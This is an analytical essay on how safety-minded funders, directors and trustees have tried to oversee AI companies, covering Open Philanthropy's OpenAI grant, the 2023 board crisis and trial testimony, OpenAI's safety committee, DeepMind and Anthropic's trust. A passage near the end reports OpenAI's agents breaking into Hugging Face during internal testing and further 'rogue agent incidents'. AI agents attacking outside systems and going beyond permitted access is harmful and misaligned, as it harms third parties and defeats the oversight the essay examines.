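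Open Philanthropy planned an informal review of the OpenAI grant each year and a fuller one at the end, but it doesn't appear to have published any of them. It did sometimes publish reviews of its grants, such as an April 2017 follow-up on the impact of, and lessons from, $1,186,000 it had given to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. The OpenAI grant, announced a month earlier, was 25 times as large. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that the foundation had finished an internal review of its AI grants and might publish a summary later. He mentioned the OpenAI grant only as $30 million of the roughly $40 million that the foundation gave to work on AI risk that year. The public record therefore consists mostly of the foundation's reasons for making the grant and later statements by people with a stake in it.

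### The case for the grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. The foundation wrote that the case for the grant "hinges" on this partnership, but it also expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial on its own. Its defenders therefore can't quite claim that it saw the money only as a way to secure the partnership.

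The foundation wanted a close relationship with the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If such AI arrived within 20 years, the foundation expected OpenAI to have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk. It also doubted that it could plan a decade ahead. A close relationship would let it respond to whatever happened, whereas a grant for one line of research would be useful only if that line turned out to matter.

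Karnofsky's plans for the board were modest. He expected to encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", to push for serious analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause, and to favour high-quality basic research. He also hoped to introduce OpenAI to groups that worked on risk. None of these plans involved slowing OpenAI down or stopping it from releasing anything, so it would be fair to judge him by how much more alignment research OpenAI did because he was there, but not by whether he restrained it.

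Open Philanthropy hoped that OpenAI would bring legitimacy to work on AI risk, and it also expected better careers for researchers who wanted to do that work. One commenter on Hoffman's blog also thought the field would gain credibility. People had often ignored the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment, and the commenter thought they would listen more readily to similar ideas from an organisation that was also building impressive systems. Hoffman called the arrangement "mutual validation". Work on AI risk has become far more respectable since 2017, but so much else has happened in AI that nobody can say how much of this is due to the partnership.

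### Housemates and advisers

The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These disclosures matter more given how the foundation said it chose OpenAI. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its technical advisers again before making the grant. It didn't say which advisers it had asked, so Amodei and Christiano may have taken no part in a decision about their own employer. But readers of the announcement couldn't tell whether the foundation's good opinion of OpenAI came partly from people who worked there.

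Open Philanthropy saw its informal ties with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would make it easier for the two organisations to talk, and they probably did. The ties also made the grant weaker evidence that OpenAI was responsible, since a funder whose friends work at a laboratory has other reasons to get involved. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which let readers of the announcement discount the endorsement.

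OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before publication. This seems to have been ordinary practice, since the Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed the follow-up on its much smaller grant. Letting a grantee check the facts is sensible, but it makes the foundation less likely to say anything unflattering. The announcement does mention one past disagreement. OpenAI stressed distributing AI as widely as possible when it launched, while the foundation thought secrecy might be safer for some breakthroughs. The foundation added that OpenAI had since published material consistent with this view, and said it no longer knew of any clear disagreements.

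### Hoffman's dilemma

Hoffman published his objection within weeks: the foundation had either enlarged a dangerous organisation or paid for the seat with its public support.

The first half of the dilemma depends on Hoffman's earlier post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which argued that OpenAI's existence made a race more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead of everyone else that it could have stopped to check its work. With a credible rival close behind, it would lose more by stopping, and each laboratory would have reason to rush in case the other was being careless. OpenAI also published its results, which could help developers who cared less about safety than either laboratory did.

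Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case OpenAI would do a different kind of harm, by drawing money, talented researchers and a good deal of Karnofsky's time away from groups that worked on alignment directly. The scenario he thought less likely now looks closer to the truth. Commenters objected that the two-sided race he described didn't exist, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had large AI research groups. Another commenter thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, had done far more than OpenAI to provoke competition in Asia. These were good objections in 2017, but they became weaker as OpenAI grew into one of the leading AI companies.

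The replies to the second half were more varied. One commenter suggested that OpenAI valued Karnofsky's input enough to give him the seat for free, and charged for it only so that it could refuse other organisations politely. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but saw it as part of his own explanation rather than an alternative to it. A donor who joins the board visibly supports the organisation, whatever the organisation thinks of his advice. Others doubted that OpenAI needed the foundation's approval.

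One commenter also said she could think of nobody, among her friends or online, who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI was serious about safety. This was weak evidence that the grant hadn't lent OpenAI credibility, since it was only a few weeks old and the people she knew had probably already formed their opinions of OpenAI.

Hoffman answered that he was worried about what would happen a year later. He imagined a newcomer who wanted to help with AI safety and was deciding where to put her resources. She would see OpenAI among the recipients of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money and take this as an endorsement. She would then notice that the foundation also funded MIRI and other safety groups, that none of them had spoken out clearly against OpenAI, and that other donors tended to follow the foundation's lead. She would conclude that the whole field endorsed OpenAI.

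The most original part of Hoffman's argument is that an endorsement by one funder can look like an endorsement by many independent experts if the funder's other grantees keep quiet. They may prefer not to criticise a decision by the organisation that pays their salaries, even if they disapprove of the grant or were never asked about it. Hoffman had no evidence that anyone was keeping quiet for this reason, but a newcomer would have had no way to find out whether anyone was.

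Someone can accept the dilemma without thinking that the board seat's harms outweighed its benefits. One commenter accepted most of the analysis of how the grant would affect people's opinions, but still couldn't decide whether the result would be good or bad.

### How much $30 million mattered to OpenAI

Hoffman's figure of 3 percent compares the grant with a billion dollars of pledges, but OpenAI's actual spending is a better basis for comparison. A later critic of the grant cited $7.9 million in cloud computing expenses for OpenAI in 2017, about a quarter of its functional expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. Another estimate, circulated in online discussions when the foundation announced the grant, put OpenAI's running costs at only $9 million a year.

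| Measure of OpenAI's resources | Amount | Size of the grant in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges from its founders and backers | $1 billion in total | 3 percent of the total |
| Expenses in 2017, worked out from its cloud computing bill | About $32 million a year | About a third of each year's expenses |
| Running costs, as estimated in 2017 | About $9 million a year | Slightly more than each year's costs |

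Both estimates are rough, but either one implies that the foundation gave enough money for OpenAI to notice. So the first half of the dilemma is stronger than the 3 percent figure suggests.

The best-informed reply comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy was set up to give away. After rereading some of the 2016 correspondence and discussing it with Karnofsky, Moskovitz put effectively no probability on OpenAI failing to start without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money before 2019 and created its for-profit arm sooner, or else its other early funders would have given more. He even hoped the grant had slowed things down. As the donor, he had an interest in believing this, and nobody can check what would have happened without the grant.

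Someone in the same discussion replied that few critics thought OpenAI would have collapsed without the grant, only that it would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from other investors. The commenter also asked why OpenAI gave up a board seat if it had easy alternatives. Moskovitz answered that young organisations normally offer seats to their large backers. He remembered the attitude of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, as friendly and relaxed, with Open Philanthropy welcome to join in and no hard feelings if it didn't. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was desperate for cash and, by Hoffman's reasoning, more likely that it wanted the foundation for its name or its advice.

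Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, its chance of at least one breakthrough was about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). The grant would have paid for 30 more, raising the chance to about 73 percent. If OpenAI could have spent the whole billion dollars, it was almost certain to succeed without the grant, which therefore added almost nothing. Moskovitz rejected the comparison. He had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen it raise money on a good story and a series of smaller achievements. The disagreement depends on how much of the billion OpenAI could have collected, and Moskovitz said only that collecting it should have been possible "in theory".

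### Karnofsky's work as a director

Moskovitz also gave the fullest public description of what Karnofsky did on the board. He said Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what could legally be said in public, and noted that it's hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Another participant in the discussion remembered a researcher at Open Philanthropy saying she thought the seat had led to positive changes, which she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

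In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky said that the board seat had let the foundation help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He believed that it had set some important precedents, and that it cared more about the risks of advanced AI than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also thought that the foundation's part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, but he didn't name any of those decisions. Patel's transcript, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, garbles his overall verdict on the grant, so that he seems to call it neither one of the foundation's better grants nor one of its worse ones.

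One documented change at OpenAI is its retreat from openness. In April 2017 a commenter on Hoffman's post credited the change largely to safety-minded employees, "and now Holden on the board". But Open Philanthropy had already described OpenAI's new position when it announced the grant, before Karnofsky could have done much as a director. He may have influenced the change earlier through friends and housemates, but that would not have required a board seat or a public endorsement from Open Philanthropy.

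A remark from 2022 suggests that his oversight had limits. When someone raised the subject of non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI, which bind people not to criticise a company, he replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. Directors can't read every contract, but he had joined the board to oversee governance as well as safety, and whether departing employees could criticise the company was a governance question.

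The strongest claim on Karnofsky's behalf came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the online discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). Greenblatt thought the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to emphasize alignment more. OpenAI did do alignment research while Karnofsky was a director. But Christiano and Amodei had been working on safety there before he arrived, and had co-written a well-known safety paper, so he can't have been solely responsible for the emphasis.

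Another defender said the grant had already proved worthwhile, citing OpenAI's July 2023 announcement that it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and the promise covered only 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. A sceptic noted that the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, it would be more than 300 times as large by 2027, and the promised amount would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of it.

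Karnofsky may still have had a great deal of influence, since a director who talks his colleagues out of a bad idea in an informal conversation leaves no record of it. But Open Philanthropy had chosen "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" as its test. After spending $30 million to obtain such differences, it could reasonably be expected to name one, even if it had to leave out the details.

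### The people who went to work there

Greenblatt thought the main possible harm of the grant was that the foundation had implicitly endorsed OpenAI, which led people from the effective altruism movement to work there. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and many worry about AI.) He estimated that such people had brought forward the arrival of advanced AI by between six months and three years, a bigger effect than most people he talked to believed in. The effect of the $30 million itself seemed tiny to him in comparison.

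He still guessed it was good on balance to have them there, because some did safety work and others gained influence. He also thought most of them would have gone to OpenAI without the grant. But if he is roughly right about the size of their effect, the grant could have mattered even if it recruited few people. If it was responsible for 2 percent of that effect, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have brought advanced AI forward by between four days and three weeks.

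A critic writing after the grant had become notorious also thought that the foundation's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there, judging by what he had seen at conferences and on job boards. This is roughly what Hoffman had predicted. An admirer of the grant and one of its harshest critics therefore agree, but both relied on impressions. Many of these recruits had friends at OpenAI, read career advice that recommended it, or wanted to work with some of the best researchers in the field. Nobody seems to have asked them whether Karnofsky's seat influenced their decision.

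There is even less evidence about other audiences. Hoffman was also thinking of donors, but no donor seems to have said publicly that the grant led them to support OpenAI. No legislator seems to have said so either, and few legislators were thinking about AI risk in 2017. The claim that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI reputational cover during these years therefore rests almost entirely on evidence about recruits.

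### Why Karnofsky left

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had worked at OpenAI and helped launch Anthropic. The relationship might have made him too generous to OpenAI in 2017, and to its rival Anthropic by 2021, while he had access to OpenAI's plans.

It's hard to see what else Karnofsky could have done. But his departure exposed a weakness in the original arrangement. His friendships had helped create the partnership, but his part in it ended because of his marriage. Open Philanthropy had bought influence that depended heavily on him, in an industry where researchers often leave to start competing companies. Nobody could have been expected to foresee Anthropic in particular. A director with fewer personal ties to OpenAI's staff might have stayed longer, but might also have found it harder to get their attention.

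Some people think that the grant was reasonable and that the real mistake came later. One of them argued that the deal lost all its value when safety-minded people lost their places on the board, and was surprised that people had seemed to do so little to keep what may have been the safety community's most important asset. Karnofsky had described the seat to Patel as lasting "for a few years", so the foundation may never have had a right to keep it. The foundation's influence may not have ended when he left. Helen Toner, who had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that same year, and there has been speculation that Karnofsky recommended her. If he did, the grant had indirectly helped choose a director who was still on the board when it tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

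The criticism does fit the foundation's own reasoning. The foundation had wanted to be able to respond to unexpected events, but Karnofsky had been off the board for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off a commercial race.

### Whether it was a reasonable bet

By 2024 some critics wanted to keep everyone involved in the grant away from decisions about AI safety. Others replied that OpenAI's later conduct couldn't show that the grant was a mistake in 2017, since a good bet can lose. Open Philanthropy had said from the start that it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact. Karnofsky told Patel that his job was to find ten things to do and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth would make up for the rest.

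That is a good defence against anyone who judges the grant only by its outcome. But the main objections didn't depend on hindsight, since Hoffman had published them by April 2017. Accepting nine failures for one success is also most attractive when a failure loses only the money. One critic calculated that $30 million would have paid for an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade, which is a real loss if the partnership achieved nothing. The partnership would also have done harm if it persuaded good engineers to work at OpenAI.

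Karnofsky is not a neutral witness. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and had joined Anthropic by July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). In the same piece, he argued that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for its competitors to copy and trying out policies that governments could later require. He has twice chosen to work from inside an AI developer, so he has good reason to hope that the first attempt did some good, but he also knows more than almost anyone else about whether it did. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could still ask OpenAI for permission to publish its answers to the questions it set in 2017.

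## What safety-minded directors, investors and trustees were able to do

The public knows much more about OpenAI's later directors than about Karnofsky, because several of them have since testified under oath about what they knew and what they tried to do. Helen Toner joined the board in 2021, the year he left. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with ties to effective altruism, had been a director since 2018. On paper, their position was as strong as a safety-minded outsider could hope for. Their nonprofit board controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its duty was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, not to enrich investors.

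Altman treated the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust OpenAI, telling an interviewer in June 2023 that this power was important. The board fired him that November, but within five days he was set to return and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

### What OpenAI's directors found out, and how

The testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Safety oversight was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they asked former directors and executives what he had told them.

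Altman apparently hadn't told the board about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing it without any board communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner has said the directors learned of the launch on Twitter.

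OpenAI's managers had an excuse for not consulting the board about ChatGPT. They thought of it as a modest research preview, outside programmers could already use much of the technology behind it, and few of them expected it to attract so much attention. Chief executives don't usually consult their directors about every product. But this release started the commercial race in AI, and few decisions could have been more important for a safety-minded director to have a say in. If managers can't predict which releases will matter, a board that relies on them to mention the important ones will miss some.

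The testimony about safety reviews is more serious because it concerns false information, not just missing information. Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Toner and McCauley said that Altman had also misled the directors by telling them a new model had cleared its safety review when it hadn't (Mint, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*). The two accounts may or may not concern the same model.

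Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said that a nonprofit's board couldn't accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was assuming the lawyer's facts without vouching for them. But his opinion is hard to dispute, because directors don't test models themselves. They ask whether somebody competent has done it, and if they can't trust the answer, they don't know what they are approving.

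McCauley testified that many smaller interactions had made her wonder whether she could trust what Sam Altman, the chief executive, was telling the board, and she described a "toxic culture of lying". She had also tried to introduce a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, partly because Altman's investments might affect his leadership, according to Proceso Digital's *Exmiembro de junta de OpenAI acusa a Sam Altman*.

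Toner had a separate dispute with Altman over *Decoding Intentions*, the report on costly signals she had co-written. *Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023 and compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. According to press reports the following month, Altman complained to colleagues that it had harmed OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company, and argued that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner has since accused him of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board.

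Altman was right that people listen to directors. But if a company benefits because having a safety expert on its board reassures outsiders, it has weak grounds to complain when they notice her doubts.

All of the witnesses had interests at stake. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Murati runs a rival AI company, and Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. Still, their accounts broadly agree, and Murati's didn't serve only one side, because she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

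### The dismissal and its reversal

By the autumn of 2023 the directors' best source was Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI's chief scientist. He had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he prepared it at the board's request, CNA reported. In an earlier deposition he said the request came from the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who had discussed the subject with him and wanted screenshots to support what he said. Many of the screenshots came from Murati.

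CNA says he spent about a year gathering evidence, while Gold and Delouya, in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, say months. Either way, the independent directors could not have assembled such a document themselves. They were part-time volunteers with no investigators, and they learned what they did because a senior employee who also had a vote decided to help them.

On 17 November, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many had a financial reason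 to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The board had made Murati interim chief executive. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Although she agreed with much of the directors' evidence, they had not persuaded her, and she pressed them for a fuller justification of Altman's dismissal. The directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the idea, and the merger did not happen. He soon regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back.

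The board never lost its legal power to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's value came from its researchers, who could leave, and from its access to Microsoft's money and computers, which depended on Microsoft's goodwill. The nonprofit itself had assets of about $19 million in 2022. It could keep control of the company, but all the employees might leave.

A common criticism is that the directors lost because they explained themselves badly. If they had published some of the evidence, or won over Murati and Microsoft beforehand, more employees might have hesitated before signing the letter. Toner later said they kept their plans secret because they expected that if Altman found out, he would do everything he could to stop them. If she is right, the directors' poor access to information also lost them support. They couldn't trust Altman to tell them the truth, so they investigated him in secret, which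 left nobody prepared to defend the decision when it became public.

The episode is also weaker evidence about safety than people often suppose. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had chosen the firm, and distrust over safety reviews is hard to separate from concern about safety. But nobody has produced evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to prevent the release of a particular model. If they had tried to stop a release, they might have met just as much resistance, or they might have met less, since a delay costs investors less than losing a chief executive.

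In 2024 Toner and McCauley, drawing on their experience as board members, argued publicly that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had tried to use their power, which harmed them considerably, and this counts against calling them accomplices. Yet until November 2023 their presence on the board had supported the claim that an independent board could remove the chief executive, which turned out to be badly misleading.

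### Altman's answers and the verdict

In May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman on the stand whether he was trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. He agreed that he had heard people call him a liar. Gold and Delouya reported that when Molo raised the former directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

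Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had said that the trial would come down to whom the jurors believed. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. Because of that finding, the jurors didn't have to decide whether they believed the directors.

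OpenAI won, but the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had been honest with his board or whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and would not have required the jury to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. No court has therefore accepted or rejected the testimony. Because it was given under oath, it deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper, particularly where people with different interests describe similar conduct. Sutskever said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose if his testimony helped Musk win.

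### OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2024 OpenAI gave safety oversight to a committee of directors that no longer included Altman. The committee had previously only made recommendations. It could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with its concerns (Fortune, 2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

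When OpenAI restructured a year later, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they obtained several commitments in return. The company must put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it. The attorneys general get regular meetings and advance notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

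Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see what it learns about safety, according to Fortune (2025). He said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. Before the agreements, however, OpenAI could have taken away any power it had given the committee in 2024. Now two state officials can go to court if it does.

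The committee still has weaknesses that Toner would recognise. When the agreements took effect, it had no permanent staff and four part-time members, all of whom except Kolter were also directors of the company whose products they might have to block. A vote to halt a major release could cost investors billions of dollars.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August and announced on 1 September that its new model, Astra, was safe enough to release under certain restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains these decisions by reference to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and does not mention the safety committee. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after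 multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that the company paused training again in September. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee ordered, recommended or opposed either pause.

This doesn't prove that the committee was idle. OpenAI said that its review of the Hugging Face attack involved outside advisers and the committee, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The committee also had the final say on releasing Astra, according to Сизов's (2026) *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then. An effective committee might prefer to settle everything in private so that managers never have to admit that it overruled them, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a committee that approves whatever it sees.

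The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, of a kind that happens before any release. OpenAI says the committee's remit covers safety practices throughout the organisation, so the committee could presumably ask about training and testing too, but it would first have to know what was going on. Before the attack, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. A few part-time directors had little chance of noticing the problem in time if full-time staff didn't.

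The attorneys general have been more visible. Rob Bonta of California opened an investigation into the breach and said his office had been engaged with the incident since the start, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI can't dismiss him, and he doesn't need its employees to like his decisions. But he can usually act only after a company may have broken the law, whereas a committee could in principle stop a project before it hurt anyone.

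### Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises a US government centre that tests frontier models, and he agreed to stay out of the centre's model evaluations and any of its work concerning OpenAI.

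In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

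Christiano wrote in his own statement that he didn't think OpenAI was on track. An expert could hardly do more to keep an appointment from misleading careful readers. But the foundation left this opinion out of its announcement. It called him an independent voice, said that people like him made its governance stronger, and quoted him as saying that alignment remained a difficult technical problem and that he was excited to help.

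His advice to judge OpenAI by verifiable behaviour also applies to the committee he joined, but much of its work is invisible from outside. The committee could publish how many releases it had reviewed, delayed or sent back for more testing without revealing anything commercially sensitive. Readers could then see whether it had ever held one back.

### Tallinn's investment in DeepMind

People can seek influence over an AI company by investing in it as well as by sitting on its board. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, worried about AI risk early and was among the first investors in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded in London in 2010. Tallinn has said that he invested partly to monitor the company's progress and to be a voice for safety among its backers. He could have reasoned that someone was going to fund DeepMind, and that the founders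 might listen to an investor who cared about safety as well as returns.

Investing gives an expert some of a director's advantages with less loss of independence. Founders talk to their investors, so Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, could learn things that outsiders couldn't. Most people had never heard of DeepMind in its early years, so his name can't have reassured many of them, though it may have impressed recruits and other investors. If DeepMind's work made AI more dangerous, the main complaint against him would be that he had helped fund it.

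An early investor's influence also ends when the shares are sold. After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Tallinn no longer had a stake he could use to press the company. DeepMind's founders had tried to guard against this loss of influence by having Google agree, as part of the sale, to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology. Google never published a list of the members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk attended, and by the end of that year he had helped to found a rival, OpenAI.

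The founders' bargaining position was strongest just before the sale, when Google wanted the company and they could still refuse. They obtained a promise to create an oversight body, apparently without public rules about who would sit on it, what it could see or how it could stop anything. After the sale they were Google employees, and they spent several years asking Google to give up some control through a more independent legal structure. Google ended the talks in 2021.

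Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has since expressed mixed feelings about the result, because a safety-minded developer is still one more developer in the race. He also said after the events of November 2023 that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes like OpenAI's, although Anthropic, in which he had invested, was building one.

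### Anthropic's trust

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. His position resembled Karnofsky's at OpenAI, except that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. While he was a director, Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude, adopted a policy tying its safety measures to the capabilities of its models, and took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. The public record doesn't show whether he influenced any of this. A defender could say that a director has less to oppose at a company that already shares his concerns, but that also makes it harder to show that he was needed.

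He left to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. His replacement, Jay Kreps, who ran a data software company, was the first director chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of its shares. These shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trustees choose a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. The trustees also get advance notice of some important decisions. Christiano was one of the original trustees, and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

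In principle, this avoids some of OpenAI's problems. Trustees don't have to run anything or confront the chief executive in a meeting. They choose directors, who have the usual legal powers of that role. Investors knew about the trust when they bought their shares, so they can't easily complain that outsiders took them by surprise.

Critics of Anthropic's trust have focused on how easily shareholders could escape its control. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not say in its 2023 announcement how large that majority had to be. Anthropic presented the provision as a safeguard in case the trust proved unworkable. That is a reasonable precaution for a new kind of institution, and Anthropic might well have been glad of it after watching OpenAI's crisis. But it also means that the trustees' powers are most secure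 when they do nothing that shareholders strongly dislike.

Other critics have objected to the people the trustees choose. Kreps and the second appointee, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined in May 2025, are known for building businesses rather than for working on AI risk. Perhaps experienced executives are better at recognising when managers are hiding something, and harder for investors to ignore, but a safety researcher would probably know better which technical questions to ask. We can't infer much from either choice about what the trust would do in a crisis, because the trustees and Anthropic's management have not been in public conflict.

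### Information, votes and people who go along with them

A director who wants to prevent something must learn of it in time, have enough votes to stop it, and be able to keep the decision from being reversed or ignored. The arrangements at the three companies failed or succeeded at different points.

| Arrangement | Information | Votes | Acceptance by staff and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's independent directors, 2023 | Late, and partly from a colleague's secret document | Enough to dismiss the chief executive | Most staff and the main investor refused |
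| OpenAI's safety committee, 2026 | A legal right to it, but few people to use it | Enough to halt a release | Unknown |
| Tallinn at DeepMind | Whatever the founders told him | Too few to block a sale | His stake ended with the sale to Google |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of some decisions | Chooses directors, up to a majority | A large majority of shareholders can change its powers |

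To stop a reckless plan, a director has to hear about it in time, win a vote against it, and have staff and investors accept the result. If any one of these is missing, the others are of little use. Suppose, for illustration, that she has an even chance of each and that the three are independent. Her chance of stopping the plan is then one in eight, and being certain to win every vote would raise it only to one in four. In reality the three are connected, since directors with better evidence should also find it easier to win votes and persuade employees. An expert who negotiates hard for a vote and relies on the chief executive's goodwill for the rest may have focused on the wrong thing.

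Information is the easiest thing for a director to ask for in advance. A director can insist on speaking to employees without a manager present, having some staff who work for the board, and getting a written list of decisions that must come to the board. With such a list, OpenAI's board might have been told about ChatGPT before its release.

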